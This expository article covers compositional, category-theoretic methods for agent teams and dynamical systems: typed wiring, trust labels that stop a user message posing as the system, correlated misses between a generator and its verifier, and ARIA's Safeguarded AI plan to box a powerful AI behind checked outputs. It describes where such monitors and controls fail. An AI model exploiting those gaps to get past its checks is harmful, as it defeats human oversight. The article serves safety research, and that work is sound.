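*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) defines an "agentic operad" with seven wire types: text, JSON (a structured data format), image, error, tool call, stop and approval. A wire may join two ports only if their types match, so an agent that outputs plain text can't feed one that expects JSON, and an action that needs an approval can't run in a diagram that has no source of approvals. Two agents can be composed side by side only if they share no memory that either can change.

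Banu gives each message a trust label based on the channel it came through, not its wording. A user's message that pretends to come from the system therefore keeps the label "user", and any action that requires more trust will reject it. The proof assumes that an attacker can change a message's contents but not its channel. It does not cover bad instructions that arrive through a trusted channel.

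Another of his theorems bounds how long a team can run. If every step uses at least some fixed amount of a budget that never refills, the number of steps is at most the budget divided by that amount. With 10,000 tokens and at least 200 used per step, a team stops within 50 steps. A budget like this would stop the endless revision in the page-length example, but the draft might be 7, 10 or 13 pages long when the tokens ran out.

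### Two checkers and their shared mistakes

Many teams include a second opinion in the hope of catching more errors. Banu's error-suppression theorem covers an action that goes ahead only if a generator proposes it and a verifier approves it. Let p be the probability that the generator makes an error, q the probability that the verifier misses one, and ρ the correlation between the two events. A wrong action then gets through with probability

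pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The same formula applies to two checkers who must both approve a draft. If each misses 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between the misses | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 1/9 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 10% |

A correlation of one ninth between the checkers' mistakes doubles the error rate, and at full correlation the second checker catches nothing that the first missed. The wiring diagram and each checker's own miss rate are the same in every row. The pair's error rate is therefore compositional only if the description of the parts includes how their mistakes are related. For anyone running such a team, it is probably easier to measure the share of errors passing the first checker that also pass the second than to measure the correlation. This share is 10% if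 the checkers are independent and 55% at a correlation of 0.5.

Banu warns that two checkers may make the same mistakes if they are built on the same model or given similar prompts or evidence. He cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A different kind of checker, such as a program that runs the code, may have less in common with the generator, but the theorem gives no value for ρ in any of these cases.

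The theorem also doesn't account for good work being rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts and their mistakes are independent, the pair rejects 19%.

Banu writes that types and structure hold by construction, while "behavioral quality under composition is empirical". In his benchmarks, components worked together without interfering, with one exception. The 1,813 tests that come with his software can find faults in the code that joins the agents, but they can't show that a team of models does good work.

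### Correct wiring, wrong answers

Banu (2026), in *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture*, asks whether such guarantees survive a move to different software. The harness is everything around the model, including prompts, tools, memory and the code that runs them. Banu takes the definition of an architecture from de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), who separate a system's organisation from the agents that realise it in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*. Their example is a car assembly line, where the wheels go on after the axle whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts.

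Banu wrote translators from his own system to five agent frameworks. The translators carry each guarantee over as a certificate, which contains a statement, its parameters and a derivation that a program can replay. One certificate rules out oscillation in a feedback loop by limiting how strongly the loop corrects itself. All the certificates he tested still passed after translation, although two of the frameworks rearranged the diagram. He says the check does not cover "output-layer correctness or model behavior". His experiment with live models used only two models and one task.

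*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) reports a case where a correctly structured system gave a wrong answer. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long conversations need shortening. In Waites's protocol, a second agent pauses the first, fetches its memory, replaces it with a summary and lets it resume, waiting for an acknowledgement each time. The compiler enforces the order of the steps.

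In a test, the protocol ran correctly and reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. Waites then asked the agent whether anything had compacted its memory. It answered no, and explained the summary in its memory as a briefing from the start of the conversation. It answered correctly after a line giving the number of compactions so far was added to its input. No check on the order of messages could have revealed that this information was missing from the agent's interface.

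### Testing whether a model respects composition

A team of Moore machines obeys the operad laws automatically, but a language model that answers questions might not. Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, turn this into a test. The operations in their questions operad are questions with blanks, and composition fills a blank in one question with another question. For example, "When did World War 2 end?", "Who was President on [date]?" and "Who was the wife of [person]?" compose to "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?"

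A model gives a candidate for an algebra over this operad, in which we fill the blanks with answers and then ask the model the resulting question. The algebra law requires the same final answer whether we ask the whole question at once or in parts. Three questions in a chain can be grouped in four ways. For the First Lady chain, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer, "Bess Truman", for three of the groupings, but answered "Eleanor Roosevelt" when asked the whole question at once.

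Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, measured this for twelve models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used four sets of 403 to 625 questions, and human annotators had split each question into two steps. For each question they compared the model's direct answer with its step-by-step answer, which takes three calls to the model.

Models with higher consistency scores were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 on the four sets. Asking the same question ten times and measuring agreement did about as well on two of the sets, but its correlations on the other two were only 0.43 and 0.46. A line fitted to eleven models predicted the accuracy of the twelfth from consistency scores alone with an average error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points when using the ten repeated answers.

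These correlations rest on twelve points each, and a stronger model may be both more accurate and more consistent for the same reasons. The results for single questions are better evidence. Across 24,624 model-question pairs, consistency still helped to predict correct answers after Bottman and colleagues controlled for how much repeated answers varied. Consistency can't replace checking the answers, though, since a model that answered "Paris" to everything would be perfectly consistent.

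They also tested five models that write out their reasoning before answering, and took the two steps from that reasoning. For these models, repeated sampling predicted better than consistency at equal cost, and combining the two did better than either alone. On one of the four question sets, consistency added nothing statistically significant in the per-question regression. The twelve-model group did not include the largest commercial systems, such as GPT-5, and both experiments covered only chains of two questions. Bottman and colleagues expect consistency to fall as chains get longer.

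## Two coupled machines and the behaviours of the whole

The writer and reviewer of the previous section alternate between long and short drafts forever, although neither alternates on its own when its inputs are constant. Some kinds of behaviour do carry over exactly from the parts to the whole, and the easiest to check is staying in the same state.

### Counting steady states

A machine is in a steady state for an input if that input leaves its state unchanged. In *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, Spivak (2015) records the number of these states in a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. The entry in row a and column b is the number of states s with u(s, a) = s and r(s) = b.

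Suppose a fan can be off, slow or fast. It outputs "still" when it is off and "running" otherwise. The input "stop" switches it off, and the input "hold" changes nothing. A shutter behind the fan outputs whether it is open or shut. The shutter takes the fan's output as its input. It falls shut if the fan is still and stays where it is if the fan is running.

| Fan's input | Steady, showing still | Steady, showing running |
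|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 0 |
| hold | 1 | 2 |

| Shutter's input | Steady, showing open | Steady, showing shut |
|---|---|---|
| still | 0 | 1 |
| running | 1 | 1 |

As matrices, these are [[1, 0], [1, 2]] and [[0, 1], [1, 1]]. Their product is [[0, 1], [2, 3]], where the last entry is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. So the pair should have one steady state under "stop", with the shutter shut, and five under "hold", two with the shutter open and three with it shut. Listing all six joint states confirms this.

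| Joint state | Next state under stop | Next state under hold |
|---|---|---|
| off, open | off, shut | off, shut |
| off, shut | **off, shut** | **off, shut** |
| slow, open | off, open | **slow, open** |
| slow, shut | off, shut | **slow, shut** |
| fast, open | off, open | **fast, open** |
| fast, shut | off, shut | **fast, shut** |

The multiplication works because the fan affects the shutter only through its output b. For each b, we can pair any steady state of the fan that shows b with any steady state of the shutter under b. If M₁ and M₂ are the two matrices, the number of joint steady states with outside input a and final output c is therefore

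Σ_b M₁(a, b) · M₂(b, c)

which is the definition of a matrix product. Spivak proves a similar rule for every wiring diagram. Placing machines side by side multiplies each entry of one matrix by each entry of the other, and feeding an output back to an input adds up the entries in which the two signals agree. (In his own example of a cascade, the product is [[1, 0], [4, 0]], which means one steady state for the first input and four for the second. The comment that follows it in the paper confuses the rows with the columns.)

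The matrix contains the information that was missing for the even-odd counters, which each keep their state on input 0 but can change state when connected. In the row for input 0, a counter has [1, 1], whereas the one-state machine that always outputs 0 has [1, 0]. A counter can stay in a state that outputs 1, and that 1 makes the next counter flip.

For two machines in a closed loop, the number of steady states is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of their matrices. In the thermostat example, the temperature of the room always rises or falls, so every entry of the room's matrix is 0. The trace is then 0 whatever the thermostat does, and the pair can never reach a steady state. The trace is also 0 with the crossed wire, which makes the temperature fall without limit, so the number of steady states doesn't show whether a system cycles regularly or runs away. The matrix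 also doesn't show stability, which is whether a system returns to a steady state after a small push.

A steady-state matrix can save a lot of work because it leaves out much of a system's detail. Spivak considers a network of six neurons with three states each and four input wires that each carry one of two signals. A full table of its updates has 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 rows, while its steady-state matrix is 16 × 16. The saving depends on machines whose outputs reveal much less than their whole state, since a machine that outputs its whole state has a matrix with as many columns as it has states.

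Spivak also suggests reading the matrix as a record of what a neuron expects, since an expected signal changes the neuron's state little or not at all. On this reading, a machine with a single state expects everything, so the count would need a further condition before we could use it to draw any conclusions about perception.

### Two kinds of arrow between interfaces

To treat other behaviours in the same way, we need maps that compare machines as well as lenses that join them. The first step is to compare interfaces. A chart from (A, A′) to (B, B′) consists of two functions:

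g: A → B

g♭: A × A′ → B′

The first translates outputs and the second translates inputs. Both go forward, whereas the second function of a lens goes back. A map from a machine with states S, readout r and update u to one with states T, readout r′ and update u′ is a function φ: S → T together with a chart between their interfaces, such that for every state s and input i:

r′(φ(s)) = g(r(s))

φ(u(s, i)) = u′(φ(s), g♭(r(s), i))

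In other words, translating and then running the second machine gives the same result as running the first machine and then translating.

For example, the four-state machine made of a ones counter and a twos counter has a map to the twos counter alone. The function φ keeps the second part of the state, and g keeps the left digit of the display. The twos counter receives the ones counter's output, not the outside input a, so g♭ ignores a and returns the right digit of the display, which is why it needs access to the output. In state (1, 0) with a = 1, the display is 01, so g♭ returns 1 and the twos counter goes from 0 to 1. The joint machine goes to (0, 1), whose second part is also 1.

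Myers puts lenses and charts into one structure, the double category of interfaces. A double category has objects, two kinds of arrow, and squares with one kind of arrow on two opposite sides and the other kind on the other two. Here the objects are interfaces, and the arrows are lenses and charts. Take a lens (f, f♯) from (A, A′) to (B, B′) and a lens (k, k♯) from (C, C′) to (D, D′). A chart (g, g♭) goes from the start of the first lens to the start of the second, and a chart (h, h♭) goes between their ends. The square commutes if, for all a in A and b′ in B′:

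h(f(a)) = k(g(a))

g♭(a, f♯(a, b′)) = k♯(g(a), h♭(f(a), b′))

The first equation compares outputs, and the second compares inputs. A map of machines is the special case in which the lenses are machines and the left chart comes from φ. Squares that share a side can be pasted together, so combining a map between two machines with a commuting square between two ways of connecting them gives a map between the connected machines. The older operads of wiring diagrams do not include this second kind of arrow. Libkind and Myers combine the two approaches in the double operadic theory of systems, where a systems theory must also specify when maps can be joined along with the systems.

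This theory also repairs a technical error in Myers' earlier formulation, which treated the joining of systems as strictly associative. Grouping three machines in different ways gives states of the form ((s₁, s₂), s₃) or (s₁, (s₂, s₃)), which correspond one to one but are not equal. In *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026) acknowledge the error and repair it a second way, using functors that exchange the two kinds of arrow. Neither repair changes the calculations here.

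### A run is a map out of a clock

Consider a machine whose states are 0, 1, 2 and so on. It shows its whole state, accepts a single input, and goes from n to n + 1. A map from this clock to another machine picks a state sₙ, an output oₙ and an input iₙ for each n, and the two conditions on maps become

r(sₙ) = oₙ

u(sₙ, iₙ) = sₙ₊₁

These equations define a run of the machine, also called a trajectory. For the thermostat in the cold room, the run maps time 0 to the state on with input cold, time 4 to on with input hot, and time 5 to off with input hot.

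Maps from other clocks give other behaviours. A map from a clock with one state gives a state, an output and an input that together form a steady state. A map from a clock whose twelve states form a ring gives a run that repeats every twelve steps, such as the heating cycle of the thermostat and room. Capucci points out that a ring of n states can wind around a ring of m states only if m divides n. A 24-state ring, for example, maps to the heating cycle by going round it twice. In continuous time the clock is the differential equation ds/dt = 1, and the maps out of it are solutions.

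Suppose a lens (f, f♯) connects a machine to an outside interface, and the connected machine has a run with states sₙ and outside inputs i′ₙ. At step n, the original machine's output is oₙ = r(sₙ) and its input is iₙ = f♯(oₙ, i′ₙ), so the run determines the signals inside. The states and these signals form a run of the original machine, and the signals fit the lens. Conversely, any run of the original machine whose signals fit the lens is a run of the connected one. So the runs of the whole correspond exactly to the runs of the parts whose signals agree with the wiring. The argument needs a clock that outputs n, because the signals inside can change at every step, and a chart can assign a different signal to each step only if the clock's output changes too.

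Myers proved this for any clock that shows its whole state. The rule for combining behaviours is the steady-state formula with sets in place of numbers. For runs, the rows and columns stand for whole histories of inputs and outputs.

In the predator–prey model, the theorem lets us solve each equation before connecting them. Let β(t) be the rate at which foxes eat rabbits and γ(t) the rate at which foxes breed, with α and δ the constant birth rate of rabbits and death rate of foxes. If R(t) and F(t) are the two populations, then

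R(t) = R(0) · exp(∫₀ᵗ (α − β(x)) dx)

F(t) = F(0) · exp(∫₀ᵗ (γ(x) − δ) dx)

The runs of the joint system are the pairs that also satisfy β = cF and γ = dR for constants c and d. These conditions put each population inside the other's formula, so we still have to solve a coupled problem. Compositional behaviours can still be hard to compute. Myers suggests that large systems with many copies of the same part might run faster if a program solved that part once for all its possible inputs, but he left testing this to future work. The set of possible inputs can be very large, since even the thermostat has 3¹² = 531,441 sequences of twelve readings.

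### Three doctrines

Lenses suit machines with outputs and inputs, but other systems join in other ways. A doctrine is a general recipe that produces many systems theories of one style. To get a theory of Moore machines, for example, we supply sets as the spaces of states and let any state change to any other. Supplying smooth spaces and velocities instead gives a theory of differential equations. (In his 2020 abstract, Myers used the word "doctrine" for the choice of ingredients. It now means the recipe.)

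Libkind and Myers describe three doctrines:

| Doctrine | What a system is | How systems join |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Moore machines | States with a readout and an update | A lens feeds outputs to inputs |
| Variable sharing | A set of possible behaviours, with some variables exposed | The exposed variables must agree |
| Port plugging | A diagram or other description, with marked ports | The ports are glued together |

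Port plugging suits Petri nets, which are diagrams of places that hold tokens and transitions that use up and produce them. One net could describe infection, in which a susceptible person and an infected person become two infected people, and another could describe recovery, in which an infected person becomes a recovered one. Gluing their "infected" places together gives a standard model of an epidemic.

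When two systems share variables, one might allow all histories in which x + y = 10, and the other those in which y = 2z. Sharing y leaves the histories that satisfy both equations. So sharing variables can only rule out histories, while gluing one net onto another adds new ways for things to change. Variable sharing is the natural choice for electrical circuits, where no wire is an input or an output.

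In an online discussion opened by Corfield (2025) with *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories*, John Baez explained why software for epidemic models needs both styles. Sometimes two models describe the same infected population, which they should share. At other times one model calculates an infection rate that another takes as a parameter, so an output feeds an input. Baez also pointed out that in the second style a wire can split but two wires cannot merge, since an input can't take its value from two places at once. Asked about the definition of a doctrine, Myers called it a "stepping-stone", and he and Baez both expect more doctrines than these three.

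Clocks connect two of the doctrines. If we replace each machine with its set of runs, it becomes a variable-sharing system whose exposed variables are the histories of its outputs and inputs. A lens becomes the condition that the signals inside and outside fit together. By the theorem about runs, connecting the machines and then taking their runs gives the same result as taking their runs and then sharing variables.

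### Machines that use chance

Maps from the counting clock can miss some runs of a random machine. A map between random machines must carry the probability distribution over the first machine's next states to the distribution over the second's. The clock's next state is certain, so the other machine's next state must be certain too. In the room with the unreliable heater, the temperature rises with probability 9/10 at each step while the heater is on. No map from the clock can include a step with the heater on, so these maps pick out only the runs in which the heater is off forever.

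*Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, by Owen Lynch, Myers, Eigil Rischel and Sam Staton, solves this problem by putting the randomness in the clock. In the simpler of its two versions, the clock's state is a list of random draws. The clock outputs the whole list and adds a new draw at each step. For the room, each draw could be a digit from 0 to 9, with 0 meaning that the heater fails. If the room starts at 18 degrees with the heater on, the list (3, 0, 7) gives temperatures of 19, 19 and 20. A map out of the clock gives a temperature for every possible list, so a single map describes the whole random process instead of one outcome. The inputs can depend on the digits drawn so far, so a controller can act at random, but they can't depend on later digits.

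The other version of the clock starts from any probability space with a record of what is known at each step, which never loses information. Lynch and his co-authors prove that maps out of this clock correspond exactly to random processes, in the standard sense, that follow the machine's law. Both clocks show their whole state, so behaviours still compose when a lens connects a machine to the outside.

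Placing two random machines side by side requires more care, because their parallel product draws the two next states independently. If two rooms read the same digit, their heaters fail at the same steps, so the rooms' runs are each valid alone but do not together form a run of the parallel product. We can fix this by drawing two digits at each step, one for each room. The same difficulty arose with the two checkers whose mistakes were correlated.

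Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, makes such correlations part of the theory. His first requirement is that a trajectory must give the joint distribution of states at different times, not only the distribution at each time. A coin that is tossed once and left alone has the same chance of heads at every step as a coin that is tossed again each time, but only the first coin always shows the same side as before. In Wang's theory each update is a fixed function with an extra parameter for the noise. To join two behaviours that agree on their shared signals, he uses the conditional product. If y is what the parts share, and x and z belong to one part each, the joint probability is

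P(x, y, z) = P(x, y) · P(z | y)

This makes the parts independent given the signals they share. This assumption about the world would be wrong for two checkers with the same blind spot, unless the blind spot is itself one of the shared signals. The construction uses a third kind of arrow, for cutting a history short, so the double category becomes a triple category. It can also handle choices with no known probabilities by naming each one and tracking where it is used.

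For machines with a set of possible next states and no probabilities, what counts as a run depends on how a map is defined. Capucci requires only that the map send the clock's next state to one of the machine's possible next states. Each map out of the counting clock is then one possible run. Lynch and his co-authors require the map to send the clock's possible next states to exactly the machine's possible next states, and their clock adds an arbitrary label to a list at each step. A map out of this clock therefore describes the whole tree of possible runs for a given choice of inputs. They know of no established definition to compare this with, and they leave open whether it is useful. Single runs seem better suited to checking whether a bad outcome is possible, and whole trees to checking whether it is unavoidable.

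### When the whole does more than its parts

A blind clock has two states, switches between them at every step and shows nothing. A map from this clock to a machine is a run that alternates between two states, or stays in one, while the machine's output and input stay constant. The even-odd counter has no such run on input 1, because that input flips its state at every step and its output changes with its state. If the counter's display is covered and the input 1 is supplied from inside the box, the state still flips but the interface stays the same. The covered counter therefore has two such runs, one starting from 0 and one from 1, and neither comes from a run of the original counter with constant output.

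A function always maps compatible behaviours of the parts to behaviours of the whole. Category theorists call a behaviour lax if this function need not match the two sides one to one. By Capucci's test for Moore machines, the match is one to one for every machine and every lens if and only if the clock's readout pairs its states with its outputs one to one. If two states of the clock show the same output, as in the blind clock, the whole can have new behaviours. If the clock's interface includes an output that the clock never shows, different combinations of the parts' behaviours can give the same behaviour of the whole.

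Whether something new appears therefore depends on what we recorded about the parts. Someone who knows the counter's full run can predict what the covered counter does, and the writer–reviewer swing is new only to someone who tested the writer and the reviewer each separately with constant inputs. Libkind and Myers make use of laxity by combining the parts' behaviours to get some of the behaviours of the whole, then studying how these differ from all the behaviours of the whole.

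Adam's *Systems, generativity and interactional effects* (2017) starts from this difference and studies behaviour that would not have occurred without interaction, such as failures that spread through a network. With Munther Dahleh, Adam traced these effects to a "veil", which hides a system's mechanisms or forgets some of its features. For example, suppose one system consists of the fact that power station A has failed, and another consists of the rule that station B fails if A does. If the veil shows only which stations have failed, it shows A for the first system and nothing for the second. Together the systems cause both stations to fail, but combining the two observations gives only A. Someone who also sees the rule can predict that both stations fail.

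Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena*, argue that a Galois connection underlies such effects. This is a pair of order-preserving maps, here between systems and observations, that matches each observation with the simplest system that would produce it. The simplest system that would produce no visible behaviour is one with no rules, so rebuilding the parts from the observations loses the rule that made B fail.

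Adam's thesis also offers a way to recover some of what the veil hides. He extracts from each system an algebraic object, such as a vector space, that measures the system's potential to produce new effects when it interacts with others. Exact sequences then link these objects to the properties of the whole. An exact sequence is a chain of maps in which each map sends to zero exactly the elements that the previous map produces. In the shortest useful case, the dimension of the middle space is the sum of the dimensions on either side, so two of them determine the third. *A Categorical Framework for Quantifying* (2023) builds on the thesis and proposes a measure of these effects that can be computed for networks. It suggests that the measure could be applied to large neural networks.

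## Two controllers in a loop and the safety of the pair

Stability, which the steady-state matrices leave out, does not pass from the parts to the whole, as two identical controllers show. Each controller has a real number s as its state, shows s, and updates by

s′ = 0.5s + k·i

where s′ is the next state, i is the input and k is a fixed number, the gain. With input 0 the state halves at every step, whatever the gain. With a constant input i it settles at 2ki. Each controller alone is therefore stable.

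Now feed each controller the other's output:

s₁′ = 0.5s₁ + k·s₂

s₂′ = 0.5s₂ + k·s₁

Adding the two equations shows that each step multiplies the sum s₁ + s₂ by 0.5 + k, and subtracting them shows that it multiplies the difference by 0.5 − k. These multipliers are the eigenvalues of the pair. For k = 2 they are 2.5 and −1.5, so any disturbance grows. For k = 0.4 they are 0.9 and 0.1, so every disturbance dies out. In the table, both pairs start at (1, 0).

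| Step | State for k = 2 | State for k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| 2 | (4.25, 2) | (0.41, 0.4) |
| 3 | (6.125, 9.5) | (0.365, 0.364) |

Both pairs have only one steady state, (0, 0), so the number of steady states doesn't distinguish them. A pair is stable exactly when k lies between −0.5 and 0.5. To be sufficient for predicting stability, a description of one controller must include how strongly it responds to its input.

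### Certificates for single machines

Amir Pnueli introduced assume-guarantee reasoning in 1985 as a way to check large programs piece by piece. Capucci and Myers give a version for Moore machines, in which a certificate consists of three conditions:

- an assumption α on inputs
- an invariant φ on states
- a guarantee γ on outputs

The certificate is valid for a machine with readout r and update u if, for every state s and input i,

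φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(r(s))

As long as its inputs satisfy α, a machine that starts in a state satisfying φ then stays in such states, and all its outputs satisfy γ.

For the controllers, let φ be |s| ≤ 1. The output is the state, so γ is |o| ≤ 1. From a state in this range, the next state can have magnitude up to 0.5 + k|i|, which stays within 1 only if |i| ≤ 0.5/k. The weakest assumption is therefore |i| ≤ 1.25 for k = 0.4 and |i| ≤ 0.25 for k = 2. Both controllers have a valid certificate, but the second tolerates a much smaller range of inputs.

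These two implications closely resemble a readout and an update, and Capucci and Myers prove a theorem that makes the resemblance precise. There is a category whose objects are sets with a predicate, such as (S, φ), and whose arrows from (X, φ) to (Y, ψ) are the functions f for which φ(x) implies ψ(f(x)). The two implications hold exactly when r and u are arrows in this category, so a certified machine is a lens from ((S, φ), (S, φ)) to ((O, γ), (I, α)). The lens that connects machines can also be certified, and the usual formula for composing lenses then gives a certified combined machine.

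### The composition rule

Suppose a lens (w, w♯) connects some inner boxes to an outer one. It is certified if

γ_in(o) and α(a) ⇒ α_in(w♯(o, a))

γ_in(o) ⇒ γ(w(o))

Here γ_in and α_in combine the guarantees and assumptions of all the inner boxes, and γ and α belong to the outer box. In words, the inner guarantees and the outer assumption must together imply every inner assumption, and the inner guarantees must imply the outer one. Writing ⊨ for "has the valid certificate" and ∥ for placing machines side by side, the rule is:

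- If w ⊨ (γ₁ ∧ … ∧ γₙ, α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₙ) ⇆ (γ, α),
- and Mⱼ ⊨ (φⱼ, φⱼ) ⇆ (γⱼ, αⱼ) for every machine Mⱼ,
- then w ∘ (M₁ ∥ … ∥ Mₙ) ⊨ (φ, φ) ⇆ (γ, α), where φ is φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

The controllers' loop has no outside input, so we only need to check that each controller's output is acceptable as the other's input. For k = 0.4, the outputs have size at most 1 and the inputs may have size up to 1.25, so the rule applies, and a pair that starts with both states between −1 and 1 stays there forever. For k = 2, the outputs can reach 1 while the inputs must stay within 0.25, so the rule does not apply. Using a smaller range |s| ≤ c doesn't help, because the outputs can reach c while the inputs must stay within c/4. The pair does leave the range from −1 to 1, since (1, 1) goes to (2.5, 2.5).

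The argument is not circular, even though each controller's invariant relies on the other's guarantee, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state. The invariants at one step give the guarantees at that step, which give the assumptions, which give the invariants at the next step. This chain breaks for Mealy machines, whose output can also depend on their current input. If two Mealy machines each copy their input, each outputs 0 whenever it receives 0. A circular argument would conclude that both always output 0 when connected in a loop, but both could output 1.

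Staying in a range is also weaker than settling down. For k = 0.5 the composition rule still applies, with no margin, but a pair that starts at (1, 1) stays there.

### What the rule misses

A failed check does not prove that a system is unsafe. Suppose the first controller has k = 2 and the second has k = 0.1. Using the range |s| ≤ 1 for both controllers fails, because the first can't tolerate inputs above 0.25. But if we narrow the second controller's range to |s₂| ≤ 0.25, both checks pass. A person or program has to search for such ranges, but checking them takes two lines of arithmetic.

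In other cases no choice of ranges will do. Take k = 0.6 and reverse the sign of one wire:

s₁′ = 0.5s₁ + 0.6s₂

s₂′ = 0.5s₂ − 0.6s₁

This pair is stable, because each step multiplies s₁² + s₂² by 0.61. But the ranges |s₁| ≤ c₁ and |s₂| ≤ c₂ would need c₁ ≥ 1.2c₂ and c₂ ≥ 1.2c₁, which is impossible for positive bounds. The certificates record only the size of each signal, so they omit the fact that one controller counteracts the other.

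Capucci and Myers' second rule, substitution, can sometimes recover such facts. It uses the maps between machines from the previous section, which consist of a function σ on states and a chart (g, g♭) that translates outputs and inputs:

- If M′ ⊨ (φ, φ) ⇆ (γ, α),
- and (σ, g, g♭) is a map from M to M′,
- then M ⊨ (φ∘σ, φ∘σ) ⇆ (γ∘g, α∘g♭).

We test a state, output or input of M by translating it to M′ and testing the result there. For the pair with the reversed wire, let σ(s₁, s₂) = s₁² + s₂². This is a map to a one-number machine that updates by x′ = 0.61x, for which x ≤ 1 is an invariant. Substitution then shows that the pair never leaves the disc s₁² + s₂² ≤ 1. However, finding σ required looking at the pair as a whole, which composition was supposed to avoid.

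Substitution also works for runs, because a run is a map out of a clock. The clock's only input is a tick, while the machine's input changes from step to step, so the translated assumption is a condition on the clock's output, the step number. This is why Capucci and Myers allow assumptions to depend on outputs. With that change, certified machines again form a systems theory in the sense of Libkind and Myers.

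For random machines, we must also define when a distribution over next states satisfies φ. If we require the next state to satisfy φ with certainty, the controller with k = 0.4 can tolerate noise of size up to 0.1. With normally distributed noise, however small, no bounded range meets this requirement.

### Lyapunov functions with slack

To show that a system settles down, engineers use Lyapunov functions. Such a function gives each state a number, which is zero only at the rest point and falls as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. For a system with inputs, the usual goal is input-to-state stability, a notion due to Eduardo Sontag. It means that the effect of the starting state fades and that bounded inputs can push the state only a bounded distance, which shrinks with the inputs. Near a rest point, this holds exactly when there is a Lyapunov function φ with

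dφ/dt ≤ α(i) − κ(φ(s))

where α(i) limits how much the input can add, and κ is an increasing function that gives the rate of decay. The condition refers only to the differential equation, so there is no need to solve it.

Capucci and Myers fit this into their scheme by replacing true and false with numbers, "implies" with ≥, and "and" with +. A differential equation with outputs then has a certificate if

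α(i) + λ(φ(s)) ≥ dφ/dt + φ(s)

φ(s) ≥ γ(r(s))

The new term λ, the slack, is the part of the decay lost in the proof. The connecting lens may need slack of its own, and slacks add when systems compose. The certificate proves stability if enough decay remains, meaning that x − λ(x) still increases from zero without bound.

A continuous version of the controllers follows ds/dt = −0.5s + k·i. Taking φ = s⁴ gives

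dφ/dt + φ = −s⁴ + 4ks³i

For a fixed input this is largest at s = 3ki, where it equals 27k⁴i⁴, so α(i) = 27k⁴i⁴ works with no slack. The connecting lens needs slack 27k⁴x because each controller's input is the other's output. For k = 0.4 this is about 0.69x, which leaves 0.31x, so s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ decays at a rate of at least 31% of its value. For k = 2 the slack is 432x, and the composite certificate is still valid but gives only the useless bound that the sum grows no faster than 431 times its value. With this φ the method works up to k ≈ 0.44, slightly below the true limit of 0.5.

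Chains are easier to handle than loops. Capucci and Myers recover Sontag's result that when one input-to-state stable system feeds another, the combined system is stable. For two controllers with k = 2 in a chain, we can use 1000s⁴ for the first, which reduces the connecting slack to 0.432x. This choice fails in a loop because it also multiplies the first controller's assumption by 1000, and the second controller must meet that assumption.

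Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work. They also want to develop the case of partly observed random systems and certify conditions on whole runs, such as returning to a safe state infinitely often.

### The programme behind the work

Both of them had grants from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to keep a powerful AI system in a sealed environment, give it a precisely stated problem, and let out only answers that passed a check. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, compared this to a mathematical box for a genie. The project did not include designing the AI system itself.

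The theory projects were to supply the language for stating the problems. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) says this language had to cover real-world dynamics, goals, safety properties and neural controllers, and expresses the hope that it might do for modelling what relational algebra did for databases after 1970. Participants at the March 2024 meeting were moving towards using one double category for systems and another for specifications, with proofs as maps between their behaviours. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which were to jointly produce one dissertation-length definition.

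The plan changed in November 2025. Baez's Azimuth post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) reported that only a few of the theory teams remained in the main project. The remaining parts were software for programming with categories, the double operadic theory, and example applications. By August 2026, ARIA listed seven of the 22 projects as closed.

ARIA also cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the required skills. The money went to the tools, and their intended uses expanded from controlling physical systems to checking software and hardware. *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 programme thesis by the current director, Nora Ammann, makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical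 software with machine-checked proofs, while a separate team attacks the results.

The work so far is mostly theory. The programme has papers on systems and certificates, and a notebook hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch. The notebook describes a kind of Petri net for random and continuous change, with a gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory as examples. It also describes an experimental language whose programs are diagrams. In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple mentioned Kolm, an early-stage database that checks proofs as many contributors build them. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme closes.

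Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were due to explain the whole framework in a main write-up of about 300 pages in September 2026. As of early December it does not appear to be public. ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as an "intended output" on 24 September, and the blog of the Topos Institute, where Myers and Libkind work, had not announced it by 5 October.

Nathan Labenz, who conducted the interview, doubted that proofs about small components add up to safety at a large scale, and he suspected that a world model only moves the uncertainty somewhere else. Dalrymple replied that the model has to support proofs that a bad outcome is unlikely, not predict what will happen, and that assume-guarantee reasoning can join such proofs across scales. The controllers with k = 0.4 are a small example of this. But their certificate holds only if each controller's real input is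 the other's output and nothing else, so Labenz's doubt about the world model remains.

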